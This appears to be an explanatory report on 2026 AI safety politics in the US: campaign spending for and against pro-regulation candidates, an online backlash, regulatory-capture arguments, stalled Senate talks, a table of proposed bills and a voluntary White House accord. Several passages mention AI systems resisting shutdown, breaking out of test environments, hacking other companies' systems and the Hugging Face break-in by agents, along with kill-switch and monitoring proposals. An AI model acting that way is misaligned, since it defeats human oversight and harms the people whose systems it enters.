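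On 23 June Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him. Other groups that favoured AI safety brought the total on his side to $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). One of these groups, Dream NYC, got its largest donations from an employee of Anthropic and an employee of OpenAI.

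Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as the AI industry spent attacking him, but he still lost. The attacks may not have caused his defeat, since observers had expected Lasher to win and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. The result also didn't give Leading the Future a friendlier member of Congress, because Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores and told both companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

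Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. On this view, Leading the Future wanted to show them what happens to someone who regulates AI without the industry's agreement, and Public First wanted to show them that it would defend such a person. The spending didn't silence Bores, who joined the other state sponsors ten weeks later in asking the laboratories to slow down. If it discouraged another legislator from writing a bill, that would be hard to detect because the bill would not exist.

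### Scott Wiener in California

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up after nearly 40 years. In May 2026 Pelosi endorsed his rival Connie Chan, a member of the city's board of supervisors. Wiener still led by double digits the morning after the June primary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi's seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026), and he and Chan advanced to a second round in November.

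Public First's most conspicuous help for Scott Wiener came in October, when the network put $3 million behind him, according to Zhou (2026) in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*. By then he had raised $5.7 million of his own, more than twice as much as Chan, according to *The Astroturf Network's Choice* by The Phoenix Project, a local group hostile to Wiener. The group still thought the race was close and suspected that his wealthy technology donors were putting voters off. Chan also had outside support from a super PAC that pro-Israel lobbying groups had been funding, according to a report recounted by The Intercept (2026).

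Chan conceded the day after the election, when Wiener led 55% to 44% with about 57% of votes counted (KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). The $3 million may have helped Wiener keep his lead, but he already had it four months before the money arrived. AI wasn't central to his campaign either. His victory statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), mentioned it once, after housing, health care, clean energy and public transport.

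Public First more plausibly made a difference in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of the state's AI law, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans in a competitive district. The network spent about $600,000 against Evans, and a super PAC concerned mainly with AI regulation had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary. But the national swing to the Democrats could have been enough to defeat Evans on its own.

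### What the money changed

The clearest effect was on the donors. After the attack on Bores, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in mid-October and said he would not give again. Stan reports that Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Both networks largely stayed out of the general election.

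There is less evidence that the money changed candidates' views. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Public First's candidates stuck more closely to its positions, but mostly because the group had chosen people who already agreed with it. It said it was backing the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy because of her previous work on AI regulation.

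Leading the Future may be able to influence AI law without winning arguments or even many close races. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". So 41 senators can stop most bills, while supporters of a new law need a majority in the House, 60 senators and usually the president's signature. A donation that gets a lobbyist a meeting can therefore be worth more to a group that wants to block or weaken a law than to one that wants to pass it. For now, this is a reason to expect the industry's money to have influence, but showing that it does would require finding senators who received the industry's help and then changed a bill or a vote.

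### The online campaign of September 2026

After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic went viral on 8 September, many accounts on X began attacking people who warned about AI as extremists, left-wing activists or members of a paid campaign. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 such posts through keyword searches. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the story and used AI tools to sort their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, which tests AI models. All nine predated Coxon's post but became much more common just after it.

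The accounts Johnston names include Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, two other groups that campaign against AI regulation, the All-In podcast and the White House. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found many posts by commentators with no known links to the industry, including a few on the left who regard talk of extinction as hype.

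This is good evidence that the industry and the government amplified the attacks, since they did so publicly and under their own names. The evidence that they organised the attacks is much weaker. Critics of AI safety would have posted more after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown even if nobody had asked them to. Johnston also chose accounts because they were promoting the story, so he can't show what share of all hostile posts came from people with industry ties. Payments, shared drafts or identical wording posted at the same time would be stronger evidence of organisation.

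Johnston sympathises with the people under attack, but he concedes that "a large number of well-funded groups" are trying to publicise AI risk and deserve scepticism as well. He complains that people who accuse others of running a paid campaign are doing something similar themselves.

A typical article from the other side, in The Dossier, says that donors led by Dustin Moskovitz have given "untold millions (maybe billions at this point)" to institutions that warn of AI doom. Moskovitz's foundation has given a great deal, but a large budget doesn't make a claim false, whether the money is the foundation's or Leading the Future's. The Dossier's stronger objection is that the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would come from the same San Francisco circles as the companies. Even honest evaluators may miss the same things as the companies if they share the companies' assumptions.

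### Is the warning a business strategy?

The most serious charge in the campaign was regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. The Dossier argues that Amodei's slowdown would impose impossible costs on smaller competitors while the leaders "pull the ladder up behind them". Vice President JD Vance suspected a "Trojan horse" that would protect established companies in the name of safety.

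Some critics on the left agree. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) describe coordination between the leading companies as "cartelization" and suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want to slow down because they are using up their investors' money so fast.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes almost the opposite accusation. He argues that AI companies avoid regulation by drawing attention to future harms, whereas tobacco companies avoided it by asking for more research into present ones. His main evidence is the timing. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction, then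 praised the voluntary rules American companies had written. He reports that she later pushed to weaken much of Europe's AI Act.

The companies can't have invented the warning, because people were discussing it on the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. They could still have exploited it, and Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely noticed the story's power than agreed on a plan. But in Europe, concern about extreme risks also led to the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, which would be surprising if the warning were a strategy to escape regulation.

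The companies' lobbying is a better test of their motives than their speeches. OpenAI asked Congress for licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, supported the ten-year freeze on state laws in 2025 and backed the Illinois safety law in 2026. At least until Illinois, this looks much like Kayser-Bril's account, in which a company welcomes regulation in general but resists particular rules. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta don't fit that account at all. They also opposed SB 1047, but Andreessen ridicules the idea that AI will kill everyone. Meta has announced $65 million for its own political committees in state races, and one of those committees aims to counter state AI rules. The industry doesn't have a common strategy, since its members are spending tens of millions of dollars opposing each other.

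The accusation of regulatory capture fits Anthropic best. The company got California's legislators to weaken SB 1047's penalties before giving the bill cautious support. It later endorsed rules that resemble its own practices, and it called for a slowdown when it was in the lead. But the state laws it supports mostly spare start-ups, and a company that wanted to keep newcomers out would have asked for a lower revenue threshold. Licensing would help established companies much more, as would an agreement that the leading companies wrote without newcomers.

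The suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger to gain prestige is harder to dismiss, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. But the warnings have also hurt the companies. Wimbish and Dayen report that Altman put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety". People who don't sell chatbots, such as Yoshua Bengio, also give much the same warning.

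Andreessen's comparison with Prohibition allows for mixed motives. Whether alcohol was harmful did not depend on the Baptists' sincerity or the bootleggers' profits. The same person can also be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, as Anthropic's staff might be if they fear AI and also own shares that stricter rules would make more valuable.

The terms of a slowdown would be a better guide to whether it was a cartel than anyone's motives. Wimbish and Dayen point to signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already setting up an organisation to write standards for the industry. The cartel charge will look weak if the organisation admits smaller companies, lets outsiders inspect its members and stays out of pricing. If the three companies write the rules alone and newcomers have to follow them, the critics will have much better evidence than they have now.

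## Why the alarm of September 2026 produced bills but no federal law

Congress could have written the rules itself instead of leaving them to the companies. On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation posts, it seemed about to do so. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Less than three weeks later, the talks had stalled. By 4 December, members of Congress had written tougher AI bills than any before but had not passed any of them.

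The start of this episode looks like one of John Kingdon's policy windows. The Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's warning had given officials a problem, specialists had proposals, and an election was eight weeks away. But when no law results, anyone can say afterwards that the window never quite opened, so it is more useful to ask what was missing.

### From momentum to standstill

John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar before Coxon posted anything. Their terms leaked to Reuters on 11 September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most capable models would owe the public a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that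 decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. According to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions.

The senators had published no text, and accounts of the power to block a model differed. The Economist, in an article republished by the Hindustan Times, understood that officials would have to persuade a court to stop a release, whereas in Reuters' version the company would have to sue. The senators were still discussing how much power to give the government, so the accounts may describe different stages of their talks.

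Over the following weekend Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slowdown, and on Monday 14 September President Trump called the danger a hoax. The next day nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the Pro-Human Assembly. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, organised the event. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes an audience that included religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. In March the institute had issued 33 principles for the movement, including one that humans must remain in charge of AI.

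People who agree on almost nothing else can accept that principle, but they would struggle to write a law together. Sanders hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a pause when they met the following week. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to stop exchanging chips and knowledge with China and to send home Chinese nationals working in American laboratories. If Bannon's policy ended most technical contact between the two countries, inspectors could hardly verify the agreement Sanders wanted.

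Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). But that morning, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had already described the chance of a law before the midterms as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was planning to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. Any senator can block such a request by objecting. Kennedy thought anything larger was impossible before the election and unlikely in the weeks after it.

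On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that he wanted to go ahead but the parties had not reached an agreement, and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### What the bills would do

Congress had many proposals. The table compares the main ones, including three that their sponsors released or revised in the week to 4 December. It draws partly on a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

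| Proposal | Sponsors | When it applies | What it would do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | AI with listed traits, such as continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until a new federal agency exists | Crowell & Moring |
| Senate draft | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | The most capable models | Impose a duty of care; let the government stop a release; override state laws | Stan |
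| Testing bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Models that developers must submit | Make government testing compulsory | Hindustan Times |
| FRONTIER Act, June version | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Suspension if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend development, release or internal use | Crowell & Moring |
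| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | Certain catastrophic incidents | Make companies keep the means to shut systems down; let the homeland security secretary order it | Crowell & Moring |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Advanced models | Require outside verification, but set no binding federal safety standards | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Before release | Require a licence | Hashim and colleagues |
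| SAFE AI Act, draft | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Before release or use inside the company | Place government evaluators in companies; set safety standards; let the commerce secretary block a release | Hashim and colleagues |

The bills' sponsors disagree most about how early the government should be able to step in. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing a model, so the company would have to show that the model is acceptable. The June version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, which The Economist reports is defined as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of both figures, so officials could have acted only by arguing that the same agents might soon do something far worse.

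The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence, which it defines by a list of traits that includes speeding up AI research and entering secured systems without permission. Existing models had already done both when the two men introduced the bill. If one trait were enough to trigger the ban, it would cover AI that companies were already selling, but if a model needed all of them, a company could argue at length over whether its model had the last one.

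The penalties range from fines to prison. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, so under it Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI. Representative Ro Khanna plans a separate bill with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

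### Which ideas came from the forums?

People argued online about several of the dangers in these bills long before any politician took an interest. A system that keeps running when someone tries to switch it off is the standard example of instrumental convergence. Recursive self-improvement, the subject of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, appears in the SAFE AI draft. The draft would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. MIRI had wanted governments to stop superintelligence for years before Sanders, who had visited its offices in February, proposed doing so.

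Most of the remedies have other origins. Governments already license medicines and aircraft, companies have long hired outside auditors for their accounts, and the duty of care comes from ordinary negligence law. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophe closely follows the one in California's SB 53, and that law's idea of safety frameworks came from companies. The kill switch has mixed origins, since MIRI argued for an "off switch" but factories have had emergency stop buttons for much longer.

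The risk-focused camp therefore contributed more to Congress's descriptions of the danger than to its legal tools. Even that influence was partly indirect. Jacobs justified her bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", which a legislator could have learned about from the news. The limits on the pace of development resemble the July letter from AI company employees and Amodei's September essay more than any forum post, though many of those employees had read the forums.

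### What blocked the Senate deal

Reporters covering the Senate talks said the main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats might not cover a model that broke into a company's computers or built a more capable successor without supervision.

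Brad Carson of Public First told The Economist that supporters of regulation might have to compromise on how easily the government could shut down an errant model, and on whether a bill should cover only the gravest dangers or also liability and children's use of chatbots. Adding children's safety would attract parents and some Republicans, but it would also draw the bill into existing disputes over online speech and lawsuits. A narrow bill would have fewer passionate supporters.

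Pre-emption made the bargaining harder. The Senate draft would have replaced state laws, as companies and many Republicans wanted. Democrats risked giving up rules already in force in California in exchange for a federal duty that a hostile administration might not enforce. Little evidence suggests that this dispute alone stopped the talks in September, but any final deal would have had to settle it. The politics had changed by December, when none of the three newest bills, including Jacobs's, would override stronger state laws.

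Timing was also an obstacle. Before a bill reaches the whole Senate, a committee normally amends it and votes on it at a session called a markup. Cruz had cancelled an AI markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The committee therefore had no agreed text when Coxon's posts made a vote on AI attractive. Kingdon's advice to have a finished proposal ready fits the Senate well but the House less well. The FRONTIER Act had existed in the House since June and had attracted 11 co-sponsors from both parties, yet it made no progress before the election.

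In the House, the obstacle was the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, who largely controls what it votes on. He said that AI companies should police themselves and that hurried regulation would make America lose "the race to China". His argument is much stronger against a moratorium than against most of the bills, because an auditor's visit or a required incident report would slow a company very little. Long delays before release could slow it more, though Anthropic had chosen to delay training its next model.

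Competition with China could also help a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill that month, after the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Congress passes the defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it doesn't need its own place in the calendar. Like the chip proposals, the AI safety bills had a scandal and existing drafts behind them, but they had no such bill to carry them and lacked the support of both parties' leaders.

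Legislation on data centres also moved faster. In mid-September House leaders scheduled a vote on protecting households from higher electricity costs, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes similar protections. Opponents of data centres wanted a kind of regulation that Congress already knew how to write. Leicht's fear that a broad popular movement might get its other demands met first was starting to look reasonable.

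In Washington, several people could each stop a law, and the most powerful of them denied that the danger existed. The obstacle in Britain was simpler. The government refused to support Alex Sobel's bill, and that alone left it with little chance.

### Trump's hoax posts and Vance's Frankenstein

Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). According to The Economist, he called supporters of a slowdown "treasonists".

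Trump's posts don't fit his administration's behaviour. In June it had restricted the release of models by Anthropic and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early draft of that month's order would have made government vetting compulsory. But officials were acting on the risk of hacking, and it is consistent to fear hacking and dismiss the risk of extinction. In his posts, Trump ruled out a public justification for a law more clearly than he ruled out government control.

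His administration also kept part of its approach secret. In September a coalition of groups asked it to publish the framework it had prepared for reviewing advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that lawmakers needed to see the framework while writing their own rules. Without it, they couldn't know which parts of the existing system a new law would strengthen, copy or contradict.

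Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive than Trump. *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026) recounts an interview on 14 September in which he said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life and worried more about surveillance and inequality. He also opposed any exemption from antitrust law that would let AI companies behave like a cartel. But *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reports that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that dealt with the risks and kept America ahead of China.

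On the All-In podcast, Vance mocked developers who said they had built Frankenstein and wanted worldwide regulation. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, as quoted in ANI's *Don't build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*. He complained that companies needing protection from Anthropic's hacking tools could not get the defensive versions. He also said that people he knew considered Amodei sincere and not engaged in regulatory capture, a more generous view than his "Trojan horse" remark suggested. In the hostile opinion piece *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) called Vance's stance a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy.

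Vance's challenge is a fair one to put to a company that says its product may kill everyone. But it doesn't address the companies' argument against stopping alone, and they would probably need the antitrust protection he opposed to stop together legally.

### The voluntary accord

On 29 September, the day Cruz and Klobuchar's standstill became public, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists Greg Brockman as OpenAI's signatory, while AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names Altman. The companies promised four layers of oversight:

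1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from entering computer systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

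Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The agreement has no legal penalty, no common method of testing and no auditor chosen by the government. The signatories said only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

None of the four layers of the 2026 accord commits a company to stop if it can't make a model safe. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model in that situation. The accord is therefore weaker on the point that matters most to the risk-focused camp. Outside audits and board oversight would still be an improvement at a company that lacked them, and the first layer deals directly with the kind of break-in that alarmed people in July.

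The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm thought this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. So the administration had encouraged a limited form of the cooperation that Vance distrusted, without giving the companies legal protection for it.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies added deadlines to the accord on 3 December. They agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would only "aim" to hold the board committees' first reviews by the January date. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but the accord gives them no clear way to judge the audit's quality.

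The Senate talks had already stalled when Trump signed the accord, so the accord can't have been the cause. It did give opponents of a law an alternative to point to.

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Bostrom and Sanders had used the term for a future danger, but in official American usage it now included chatbots on government websites. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

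### Was AI risk becoming a party issue?

The party leaders had divided by mid-September. Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, who led the Democrats in the House and Senate, called for urgent action, while Trump and Johnson resisted it. Carson, who campaigns for regulation and has reason to make it sound inevitable, predicted that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 would support "a pause of some kind".

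Below the leaders, the division was much less clear. Hawley worked with Blumenthal on testing and with the Democrat Chris Murphy on liability for hacking by AI agents. The Republican Nathaniel Moran became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety, which more than two dozen members had joined by the start of December. Democrats also disagreed among themselves. On 14 September Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed a project to rebuild the party's ties with the technology industry. Ron Conway, who had also funded Leading the Future, paid for the project.

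Voters had not split cleanly along party lines either. The Economist reported that eight in ten Americans supported regulation even if it slowed innovation, a majority that must have included many Republicans. But people often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from their party's leaders, and Trump had only just started calling AI risk a hoax, so Republican voters' views could still change.

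The FRONTIER Act is the most worrying case for supporters of a bipartisan law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June, but by December Lori Trahan was going ahead with a revised version that he had not joined. He may have disliked only particular changes, and the two were still talking. The SAFE AI draft had one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, whom Public First had supported. Her sponsorship shows that a Republican could still back strong rules, but it doesn't show that many Republicans would.

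### The Democrats' plans for January

The midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to choose which bills get hearings and votes, but they will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, overriding him would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

The Democrats also had to decide which committee would be in charge of AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee, and Chris Van Hollen supported a joint one with the House. Cruz told the Associated Press that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". Some incoming Democratic House chairs had the same objection. Schumer, whom his colleagues re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not taken a side.

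Some new members of Congress will bring their own proposals. Scott Wiener wants independently verified safety standards, fines and protection for whistleblowers, which would restore at the federal level some of what he lost in California. Outside Congress, the group Irreplaceable has started a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Owen Daniels of the think tank CSET suggested instead that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework. That framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, so a compromise built on it could pass without addressing the danger that started the argument.

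The bills became stronger after the September talks failed, although Kingdon's theory might suggest that the policy window would close. But most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, so a law signed in January 2027 would not fully apply until July 2028. Only the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. Amodei had warned in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of agents might be 6 to 12 months away, well before the law would fully apply.
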